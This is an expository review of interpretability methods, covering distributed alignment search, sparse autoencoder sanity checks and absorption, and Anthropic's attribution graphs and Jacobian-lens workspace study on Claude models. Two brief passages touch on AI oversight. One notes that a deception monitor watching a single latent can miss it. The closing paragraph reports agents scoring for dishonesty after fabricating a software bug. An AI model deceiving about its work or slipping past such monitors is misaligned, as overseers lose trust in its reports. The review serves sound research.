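The theorem covers swaps that insert values from actual inputs, as the swaps on Alpaca do. It holds, roughly, because the activations identify the input completely. An unrestricted map can use them like a lookup table in which every swap has an entry that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. Sutter and colleagues consider their conditions reasonable for language models, but accept that the second and third can fail.

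They also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. One experiment repeated a test from the original DAS study, in which a small network receives four items and decides whether the first two are equal *if and only if* the last two are. With rotations, the score fell sharply in the third layer, as in the original study. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared, and the most complex map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

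The team then searched Pythia language models for a simple algorithm for the indirect object task. Its only variable is whether the two names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA. Non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained models of every size, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 training steps, but an eight-layer map matched the algorithm to it nearly perfectly throughout training. These results go beyond the theorem, because an untrained model doesn't solve the task. Rotations came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and their score rose roughly along with the model's accuracy.

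The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but researchers may not be able to find it from a limited number of examples. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, it scored low. In the equality task, they also failed to match an algorithm that first copies one of the items, probably because their map was too small. Generalisation tests therefore help guard against overly flexible maps, but they do not detect dormant pathways.

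### Which maps to allow

Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy. They recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the network represents the relevant information linearly, and some compromise otherwise. Researchers had the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information out of activations. A powerful probe can memorise the answers instead of finding them in the network. Proposed remedies included measuring how much a probe can memorise and reporting its accuracy together with its complexity, but none became the accepted solution.

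*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) also treats the choice of permitted maps as central. Neuroscientists commonly use linear maps to compare brain activity with computational models, though some consider them too permissive and others too restrictive. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences store information non-linearly, but the paper reports no known variable in pretrained large language models that has both a causal role and a non-linear representation. This supports starting with linear maps, but researchers who search only with linear maps are unlikely to discover exceptions.

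Other work adds further conditions. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that exact agreement between an algorithm and a network under intervention does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. A claim about location also requires a separate part of the network for each variable. This requirement alone would not exclude the maps of Sutter and colleagues, who assign separate coordinates to each variable after applying the map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector, which prevents a map from amplifying a weak signal into a strong one. Rotations never lengthen a vector, so this condition does not exclude dormant pathways.

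*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can mislead in another way, by linking causally unrelated features so that together they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one experiment, which used maps more flexible than a rotation, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Always choosing the simplest map doesn't solve the problem, because rotations failed to find meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and then checking carefully for false pathways.

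Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they measured, the interventions they used and the explanations they can't distinguish with their evidence. For Alpaca, the quantity is agreement with the algorithm's answers, and the interventions are swaps along linear directions at one token and layer. The explanations that can't be distinguished include the first two algorithms and possibly more detailed versions of them.

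The original DAS study matched a representation to a variable for whether one word's meaning entails another's, with a perfect score, but that representation could be split into separate representations of the words' identities. The representation of equality in the other experiment could not be split this way. The same check on Alpaca would show whether the directions for "above the lower bound" hold the result of the comparison, or only the two amounts from which later layers compute it.

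## Sparse autoencoder features: testing the units that later claims rest on

The search for variables in Alpaca began with algorithms that people had written down, but often nobody knows in advance which variables a model uses. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction stands for. If they then build a circuit from these directions, every claim about the circuit depends on the directions being suitable units.

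### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE is a network with one wide hidden layer that learns to reproduce its input, in this case an activation $x$ from the model under study. Researchers call each hidden unit a latent. A latent has a detector in the first half of the network (the encoder), which sets how strongly it fires, $z_j$. It also has a direction $d_j$ in the second half (the decoder), which the SAE adds to its output in that proportion:

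$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here $f$ is a function such as ReLU, and the two $b$ terms are learned constants. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard training objective, averaged over many activations:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|$$

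The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, so most latents stay at zero for any given input, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. A popular variant, TopK, drops the activity penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents for each input.

The hidden layer is wider than the activation to allow for superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that methods such as principal component analysis cannot find more directions than the activation has dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 latents for Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model whose activations have 2,304 numbers per token. About 160 latents fired at a time in their main comparison.

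A sparse autoencoder's training objective does not measure whether the learned features are meaningful. Researchers hope that if an activation is a sum of a few features, the autoencoder will get the lowest loss by reconstructing it from those features.

### Five claims in one label

To label a latent, researchers collect the texts on which it fires most strongly and look for what they have in common, or ask a language model to do so. Suppose the top texts for one latent all contain plural subjects. "This is the feature for plural subjects" then combines five claims:

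1. The latent fires on plural subjects.
2. It fires on little else.
3. It fires on all plural subjects, or nearly all.
4. The network uses its direction when it chooses a verb.
5. It is a natural unit, rather than one of many equally good ways to divide the activation.

Top-activating texts support only the first claim. Automated scoring goes further by testing a latent's description on new texts. Korznikov and colleagues gave a language model up to 15 top-activating texts for each latent and had it write a description. A second copy of the model read the description and 100 new texts, half of which activated the latent, and predicted which ones did. The latents of a fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on average, where guessing would give 0.50.

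That score is easy to overrate because half of the test texts activate the latent, while few ordinary texts do. Suppose a latent activates on 1% of ordinary texts, and a judging model using the description predicts correctly for 90% of the texts that activate it and 90% of those that don't. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, the model would flag 900 of the 1,000 that activate the latent, but also 9,900 that don't. The latent therefore doesn't activate on about 92% of the texts judged to fit its description. Some of these may be the judging model's mistakes, but the score doesn't separate them from failures of the third claim.

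### Absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested the third claim using the first letter of a word, which is always known. They compared the best latent for each letter with a linear probe trained on labelled activations. None of the published Gemma-2-2B SAEs they tested matched the probe. Latents in the sparser SAEs seldom fired on words beginning with other letters, but missed many beginning with the right one. Those in the less sparse SAEs missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

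One latent in layer 3 looks like a detector for words that start with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its firings that are correct with the share of S-words it detects, is 0.81. But it does not fire on "short". Another latent fires on that word and its variants instead. This second latent's direction has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). That is about a fifth of the first latent's similarity, but the second latent fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream.

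Chanin and colleagues confirmed this by ablating latents. Ablating the "short" latent harmed the model's answer about the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent. After they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. Gemma does represent that "short" starts with S, but for this word it does so through the "short" latent instead of the one labeled "starts with S", which the team calls absorption.

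Absorption lowers the training loss. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With one latent for each, both fire at strength 1 on "short", and the activity penalty is 2. If the "short" latent instead points midway between the two directions, it rebuilds the same activation alone at strength $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about 1.41 and the reconstruction is still perfect. The team trained an SAE on artificial activations with four features and found that it recovered all of them when they occurred independently. Absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

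The team measured how common absorption is by looking for words that the probe classified correctly even though none of the letter's own latents activated. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest ablation effect and partly aligned with the probe's direction. They found absorption in all of the several hundred SAEs they tested, and it was more frequent in wider and sparser ones. The count is probably too low because it misses cases in which several latents absorb the feature together. However, the thresholds came from manual inspection, and the tests on language models covered only first letters. The explanation should apply to any property that always accompanies a more specific one, as "animal" accompanies "dog", but that is an extrapolation.

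### Whether the network uses a latent

Evidence for the fourth claim comes from ablating latents or adding their directions to the activations. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) built circuits of latents for subject-verb agreement, the task in the invented chain. In Pythia-70M, a circuit of about 100 units accounted for most of the behaviour, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half. In Gemma-2-2B, the figures were about 500 units and 50,000 neurons. People who rated the units in Pythia found latents considerably easier to interpret than neurons.

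The comparison somewhat favors the latents. An SAE never reconstructs an activation exactly, and the circuits also include the reconstruction errors as separate units. Each error is a whole vector with no interpretation, so Marks and colleagues accept that comparing one with a single neuron is unfair. When they removed the errors in the residual stream, the circuits' faithfulness dropped severely, which means the model relies on information the dictionaries lack. The score also excludes the first third of each circuit, because early latents respond to specific words that differ between the training and test prompts.

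The latents in the circuits do matter, though, because ablating only a few of them eliminated the behaviour even with all the errors left in place. For sentences like "The girl that the teachers see", the team chose circuits small enough to label by hand. They found latents that detect the number of the noun, mark where the relative clause begins and ends, or promote one form of the verb. These hand-labelled circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21 in both models, so they explain a modest part of the behaviour.

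A latent can have a real effect and still be a poor direction for steering. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) compares 15 SAEs for steering an astronomy model. All 15 beat a random direction of equal length, but 13 did worse than a baseline that needs only one subtraction. Changing only the random seed moved the result by up to 18.4 percentage points, and reconstruction quality did not predict which SAEs would steer well. This is one target in one unusual model, but a causal test of a single SAE could clearly give a misleadingly good or bad result.

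### Whether two autoencoders find the same units

If latents are natural units, SAEs trained from different random starting points should learn the same ones. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) pair the latents of two SAEs to maximize total similarity, then average the pairs' cosine similarities. They cite earlier work in which as few as 30% of the features of standard SAEs overlapped between runs, but their own TopK SAEs reached an average similarity of 0.80 on a language model's activations. Labels were also more similar where agreement was higher.

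An average cosine similarity of 0.80 is too high to be due to chance, since the closest of 74,000 random directions in a space the size of Gemma's would have a similarity of only about 0.1. But that average could mean that every latent is about 37 degrees from its match, or that four fifths of them match perfectly and the rest not at all. Agreement also varied with how often a feature occurs, so a claim about one latent requires that latent's own similarity score.

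Song and colleagues argue that TopK does well because its training aims at conditions under which only one dictionary is possible. The dictionary is unique, except for the order and scale of its entries, if exactly $k$ latents fire each time, the reconstruction is perfect, no two combinations of $k$ latents produce the same activation, and there is enough suitable data. In a test with 16 artificial features in eight dimensions, TopK's similarity to the true features was 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE.

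Korznikov and colleagues ran a harder version with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. A close relative, BatchTopK, recovered three features, although it explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. When a few features were common and most were rare, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of them and three other designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right units. The conditions that favour TopK in theory also may not hold in a language model.

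Stable directions do not guarantee stable labels either. Labels come from the pattern of which latents fire, and *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that this pattern is often unstable even where the directions are fairly stable. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise concludes that similar functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features. Even if all runs agreed perfectly, the fifth claim would remain open, because absorption lowers the training loss and every run could absorb the same words in the same way.

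The size of the dictionary also affects which latents an SAE learns. Leask and colleagues (2025), whose results Lin and Liu summarise, inserted latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and found that the smaller one lacked about a third of them. They also trained an SAE on the directions of another SAE and found that single latents broke down into combinations of others. Chanin and colleagues mention a latent for "Einstein" that splits in this way into "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

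Lin and Liu conclude that if no standard set of features exists, attributing behaviour to individual features is unjustified. The missing third alone doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because a small dictionary can be incomplete and still have good entries. The splitting is stronger evidence, because it shows that a latent can be made of smaller units. Training larger SAEs may not solve these problems, because absorption increases with width.

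### Random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Their standard analysis tested many spots in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some spots appeared to predict the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes similar results in AI, including one where a simple probe on a language model with random weights predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

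Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied this null baseline to SAEs by training them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 latents per SAE, then judged whether marked words in a text fitted each label. In many settings, the latents of the random models scored about as well as those of the trained ones, especially in the larger models. Scores fell to about chance only in a control that gave each word a new random input vector every time it appeared.

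The labels for the random models' latents can be correct. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations, so an SAE can find a latent that fires on "trainers" or "tasks", and a label that mentions the word is accurate. But such a latent doesn't reflect anything the model learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference in how many different words activate a latent. Latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words in the trained models, but still to only one or a few in the random models. The team claims only that the average label score fails to show anything extra that SAEs find in trained models, not that SAEs find nothing extra.

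*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing every finding with the same analysis of a randomised network, but calls this a very low bar. More broadly, it proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate of an unknown quantity. Researchers would state which rival explanations they considered, check whether their data could distinguish between them, and report the remaining uncertainty. For example, they could report a feature's label with the range of results over several seeds and dictionary sizes. If many explanations fit equally well, the range would be wide, and readers could see that the label was partly arbitrary.

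### Random dictionaries

A random network tests whether the findings depend on what the model learned, while Korznikov and colleagues tested whether they depend on what the *SAE* learned. They used the trained Gemma model but restricted the SAE's training in three ways. One version had its directions fixed at random values, and another had its detectors fixed at random values. In the third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity with their random starting values stayed at 0.8 or above.

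| SAE for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B | Explained variance | Identifying a concept from one latent | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The editing test transfers latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French, and the score averages success on both. Label scores were also close, at 0.88 for directions near random values and 0.90 for the fully trained SAE.

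Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines match trained SAEs, but this is true only if one picks the best of the three baselines for each measure. None comes close on all of them. Across layers and models, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for identifying concepts and 20 of 30 for editing. The most successful baseline is also less random than it sounds, because a direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its starting value can still learn to have a similarity of about 0.6 to a true feature. But when the team raised the limit to 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 to a true feature, the editing score was still 0.68. Scores do depend on what an SAE has learned, but much of a good score can be achieved without that learning. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, some will fit almost any concept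 by chance.

The best evidence for learned dictionaries comes from *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), which uses latents to match corresponding items, such as terms in different languages. As a control, it replaces the SAE's encoder with a random one of the same width and sparsity. A rule fixed in advance required the learned latents to win clearly on at least 12 of 16 tasks, and they did so in 16 of 17 comparisons. The random latents did worse than the model's unprocessed activations on every task. Because these tasks use many latents together and need no labels, the result supports the dictionary as a whole more than any single latent in it.

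Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than a judgment on SAEs. They also reject the defence that latents are meaningful only in groups, because researchers label and manipulate them one at a time. Song and colleagues report that others regard SAE features as useful decompositions rather than a complete and universal list. That position is reasonable, but researchers who take it give up the fifth claim and have to show what each decomposition is useful for.

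### Which later claims depend on the units

Claims about measured effects depend least on the choice of units. If adding a latent's direction makes the model choose "are" more often, that remains true even if the latent has the wrong label or splits into finer parts. A finding that a set of latents accounts for most of a behaviour also holds, provided the researchers include the reconstruction errors in their measurement. Results about attention heads, such as those on the indirect object circuit, don't involve SAEs.

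Claims that something is absent are the most vulnerable to feature absorption. In the invented example, suppose the "plural subject" latent does not activate on "The keys to the cabinet" because a latent for "keys" has absorbed its direction. A researcher who relied on the label would conclude that the model had missed the plural. Ablating the inactive latent would change nothing, which would seem to confirm the mistake. Chanin and colleagues stress that anyone who monitors a model for deception by watching one latent runs the same risk.

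Claims about algorithms are in between. With absorption, a circuit diagram would show separate routes from "keys", "dogs" and other nouns to the plural verb, so the model would seem to have memorised a list when it actually applies a general rule. The diagram could still be highly faithful, because the latents would carry the right information despite being mislabelled. Korznikov and colleagues did not test transcoders, the related networks used to build attribution graphs, and do not claim that their figures apply to them. To check a claim about an algorithm, researchers can compare the latents with a probe on labelled examples and repeat the analysis with an SAE of another size and seed.

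## Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku: a chain built on a substitute model

SAE latents describe what a model's activations contain, but not how one feature leads to another. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains a method that the AI company Anthropic developed for tracing these steps in its own models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. The researchers trace the steps in a substitute they trained to imitate Haiku's MLP layers, not in Haiku itself. Every finding therefore needs an extra link, the claim that the substitute works the way Haiku does.

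### From the substitute to the graph

Whereas an SAE reproduces an activation, a transcoder takes in the *input* of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's *output*, so it imitates a step of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues call its hidden units features, and as in an SAE, only a few of them are active at a time. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. If $a^{\ell'}$ stands for the feature activations at layer $\ell'$, the predicted output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ is

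$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

The largest transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active at each token. The method has seven steps, and nearly every one adds a claim to the chain:

1. Train the transcoder. Its features are supposed to be suitable units for describing what the MLP layers do.
2. Put it in place of the MLP layers. It is supposed to compute their output in the same way.
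3. For one chosen prompt, add error terms and freeze the attention. Whatever these fixed quantities hide is supposed not to be the crux of the computation.
4. Compute the attribution graph, whose arrows are supposed to show which features cause which.
5. Prune the graph. The discarded parts are supposed to matter little.
6. Label the remaining features and group them. The members of a group are supposed to do the same job, and the label to describe it.
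7. Intervene in Haiku itself, to check whether the effects that the graph predicts occur there.

The error terms in the third step are the differences between the real MLP outputs and the predicted ones on that prompt. With these added back, and with attention patterns and normalisation factors fixed at their original values, the substitute reproduces Haiku's activations and answer exactly. This match is guaranteed by construction, so it is not evidence that the substitute and Haiku use the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compare the substitute to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point but can diverge from it elsewhere.

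Freezing the attention makes the effect of one feature on the input of another linear. The arrow from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a "Texas" feature has an activation of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, the arrow between them has a strength of 2. The strengths of all the arrows into a feature add up to its total input.

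The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. The researchers then group features by hand, because single features are often too specific. For example, they collected twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. They label each feature mainly from the texts that activate it, so the labels have the same weaknesses as those for SAE latents.

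### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, by identifying Texas as the state and then finding its capital, or it could use a memorised association between the two cities. In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features. "Texas" and "say a capital" then both promote "say Austin". The graph also has direct arrows from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to use both the two-step route and the shortcut.

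Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels and groups before testing these claims in Haiku. They first inhibited one group at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. Inhibiting "say a capital" led Haiku to produce words that were not capitals.

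The team then traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas", which Haiku correctly answers with "Sacramento", and found a group of "California" features. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento". Other swaps also worked, although features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly.

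An arbitrary disturbance would almost never produce the capital of the inserted state, so the swap is strong evidence that later parts of Haiku can use these features to choose a capital. It provides much less evidence about the other links in the chain.

| Link | Claim | What the swap contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | The "Texas" features are natural parts of the computation | Almost nothing, because the team swapped the whole group and any other division of the same information would pass |
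| Location | These features influence the answer | Strong support |
| Role | They represent the state whose capital Haiku has to name | Strong support |
| Connection | "Dallas" features activate them | Nothing, because the swap overrides whatever "Dallas" supplies |
| Algorithm | Haiku normally gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas | Some support for the route, but no measure of how much the shortcut contributes |

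The connection from "Dallas" to "Texas" therefore rests on the inhibition experiment, which is a weaker test than it looks. To change a feature, the researchers recalculate the MLP outputs over a range of layers, hold those outputs fixed, and keep the original attention patterns. Under these conditions, the direct effect of one feature on another follows largely from the same weights that determine the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues accept that the experiment is "nearly forced" to confirm direct effects, and in some layers it is certain to. The effects further along, on "say Austin" and on the answer, are the informative ones, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in what Haiku writes.

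The interventions are also strong, which complicates their interpretation. Setting a feature to zero often changes the answer too little, so the researchers use negative values. When they insert a feature, they often activate it far more than usual, and they typically choose the range of layers with the largest effect. The experiments therefore test the direction of an effect much better than its size. Unusual values could also activate a normally dormant pathway, as Makelov and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. Such a pathway could also produce "Sacramento", so the swap alone does not show that Haiku normally relies on the pathway that produced the answer.

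### The right output by a different route

Suppose that an early layer of the original model detects "Dallas", a middle layer adds "Texas", and a late layer reads "Texas" and adds "Austin". Because the "Texas" signal always accompanies the "Dallas" signal on normal prompts, a cross-layer transcoder can use a single "Dallas" feature that writes "Texas" into the middle layer's output and "Austin" into the late layer's. The substitute model then matches the original's output at every layer on those prompts. But if a researcher deletes "Texas", the original model no longer produces "Austin", whereas the substitute still does.

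Training can even favour this shortcut. For small activations, the penalty on a feature is roughly proportional to the combined length of the vectors it writes. One feature that writes both outputs therefore incurs a smaller penalty than two separate features, for the same reason that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss.

Ameisen and colleagues give a possible real case, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contains a path of seven "Copenhagen" features in a row, and "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce one another. The cross-layer transcoder's graph reduces the seven to features in the first layer and doesn't show the reinforcement. This graph is much easier to read, but if the model does build up the signal across layers through this reinforcement, the graph shows the wrong mechanism.

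Ameisen and colleagues use the term mechanistic faithfulness for how closely the substitute's mechanism matches the original's. They measure it by disturbing both networks in the same way and comparing the results. In an 18-layer research model, the resulting changes in the two networks had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger transcoders reconstruct activations better but did slightly worse on this test.

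A second test, over 20 prompts, found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the influence of one feature on another in the graph and the effect of ablating the first feature in the real model. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement arises because the experiment guarantees some of the direct effects. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that their descriptions may be accurate only "at a very coarse level".

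### How often the method works

Without error terms or frozen attention, the best substitute for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The team excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with at least 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. The figure does not apply to Haiku, whose transcoder has a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the 18-layer model.

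The team illustrates the role of error terms with one graph from the research model, in which about 20% of the input to the important nodes comes directly from error terms. But 39% of the influence on the output originates in error terms, and only 61% in the words of the prompt. This share is larger because errors enter at every step and accumulate along a path. If each node receives a fifth of its input from error terms, only $0.8^2$, or 64%, of the influence over two steps comes from anything else.

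Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They call the published cases a biased sample and present them as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The Dallas result is therefore not an estimate of how often Haiku reasons in two steps.

Many of the failures come from the frozen attention. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has arrows from the earlier "Sally" to the answer but leaves out the induction mechanism that makes the model attend to that word. Older methods could find this mechanism. The graph for a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War shows that Haiku copies the letter B from the correct option, but not how it identified 1945 as the correct year.

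Error terms can also hide the most important part of a computation. When a user scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the team could not trace why Haiku refused. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even though a model may answer because something has switched off its "can't answer" features.

### Checks by other methods

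Anthropic has not released Haiku's weights, so outside researchers can repeat the procedure only on other models. The open-source library *circuit-tracer* computes attribution graphs for models with trained transcoders and lets users intervene on the features. But repeating the procedure with the same kind of transcoder would rely on the same auxiliary assumptions, so agreement with a different method is stronger evidence.

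Work on addition shows some agreement of this kind. On the prompt "36+59=", the graph for Haiku has one path that determines the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. Ameisen and colleagues report that Nikankin and colleagues had already found a similar mix of heuristics by studying neurons in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark, working at the same time as Anthropic, started from how models represent numbers and arrived at a version of the Clock algorithm. The three accounts share many components but describe the algorithm differently, and some important features in Haiku, such as one for numbers that start with 95, do not fit a description in terms of waves.

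The effects of the interventions on addition were only partly predictable. When the team inhibited the features for the final 6, Haiku output 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. By the same logic, inhibiting the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku output 91.

Ameisen and colleagues suggest training transcoders directly for mechanistic faithfulness and extending the graphs to explain attention. Another option is to train language models whose own weights or attention are sparse, so that no substitute model is needed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys such designs.

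For hidden steps like "Texas", useful evidence comes from a later Anthropic study that needs no transcoder, Gurnee and colleagues' *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ affects the final layer at the same token and all later ones. The team averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

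$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Combining $J_\ell$ with the model's output weights gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary. On average, a small change in that direction raises the token's logit, now or later, more than an equally small change in any other direction. Researchers read an activation by finding the tokens whose directions it matches best. This reading replaces all the later layers with a single matrix, so it too relies on a crude substitute. The interventions don't rely on a substitute, because the team changes an activation along these directions and then lets the real model continue.

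On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team swapped the directions for "spider" and "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts with a hidden step, such swaps produced the predicted answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

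The "spider" direction might have contained part of the answer "8". To check this, the team also swapped the answers directly, and found that swapping the hidden step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers. So a method with different assumptions now provides good evidence that Claude models use intermediate steps like the one in the Dallas example, although the two teams overlap and the models are newer than Claude 3.5 Haiku.

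### The parts of the global workspace claim

Gurnee and colleagues make a much broader main claim, that language models contain something similar to the shared workspace of global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to that theory, the brain's many specialised processors work separately, and information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a workspace that all of them can read. The team calls the language model's version the J-space. It consists of the activations that a small number of lens directions can express together. The claim has five parts about what the J-space does and three about its structure.

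| Claim about the J-space | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model can report its contents | Exchange the item the model has thought of, such as soccer, for another | New item among the top five answers in 88% of trials |
| The model can control its contents | Ask the model to think of something while it copies unrelated text | The concept often appears in the readout, but almost never without the instruction |
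| It carries hidden steps of reasoning | Exchange the hidden step | Predicted answer in 54% to 70% of trials |
| Many operations can use the same content | Exchange one country, month, animal or number for another in 16 kinds of prompt | Predicted answer in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength |
| Automatic processing does not need it | Exchange "Spanish" for "French" while the model works on a Spanish passage | Answers about the language change, but the model still continues the passage in Spanish |
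| It operates only in the middle layers | Blend the inputs for two country names | From about 38% of the model's depth, the activation settles on one of the two |
| Its capacity is limited | Count the directions that are active together | Typically about 25, with no more than 10% of the variance |
| The model broadcasts its contents | Disable the 1% of attention heads that best relay these directions | Reports of an inserted concept fall from 54% to 9%, with no such fall for random heads |

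Some of these results are stronger evidence than others. Gurnee and colleagues point out that some link with verbal report is guaranteed, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the output. They therefore also split independently obtained representations of a concept into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside accounted for only 6% to 7% of the variance, but swapping it changed the report in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

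A similar experiment on reasoning gave 61% and 28%, and the 28% fell to 6% when the team blocked the remainder from acting through the J-space. The team had built these representations without the lens, so the result supports the claim that the J-space has a special role.

The evidence for deliberate control is weaker. Just mentioning a concept could bring it into the J-space almost as strongly as an instruction to think about it. The capacity result is a measurement rather than an intervention, and it depends on what counts as one item. Only about six unrelated words from a list were present in the J-space at a time, but when the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 were present, including words the model had not yet read. The team interprets this as the model representing the category.

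The broadcast claim also rests on the finding that MLP layers amplify lens directions up to about ten times as much as random ones. Some of this difference is expected, because the lens finds directions that have a large average effect on the output, and directions that later layers amplify are more likely to have one.

The selectivity result is the hardest to explain this way, because if the "Spanish" direction were simply powerful, swapping it should have disturbed the continuation as well as the answers. The team made the swap only at the question's tokens, so the model could still have read the language from the passage, but it could also have done so in the tasks where its answers changed. In a broader test, the team removed the ten most active lens directions at each token. Heavy removal reduced accuracy on questions with a hidden step to almost zero but hardly affected sentiment classification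 or multiple-choice questions.

### What the name "global workspace" adds

Each of the eight claims can be stated without the name. Using the name adds the claim that they describe properties of one shared system. Gurnee and colleagues searched only for representations that a model can put into words, then found that these also had the other properties, which is some evidence for the broader claim.

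The workspace account also leads to the prediction that if a model reasons silently with the same representations it uses for speech, training what it would say about a situation should change what it does there. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections when someone interrupted a task, then tested it without interruptions. On tasks in which an agent had fabricated a software bug, the model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the lens directions for words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22 but left the score at 0.25 for the model without this training. This supports a link between speech and silent reasoning, but the result could hold even if the rest of the theory were false.

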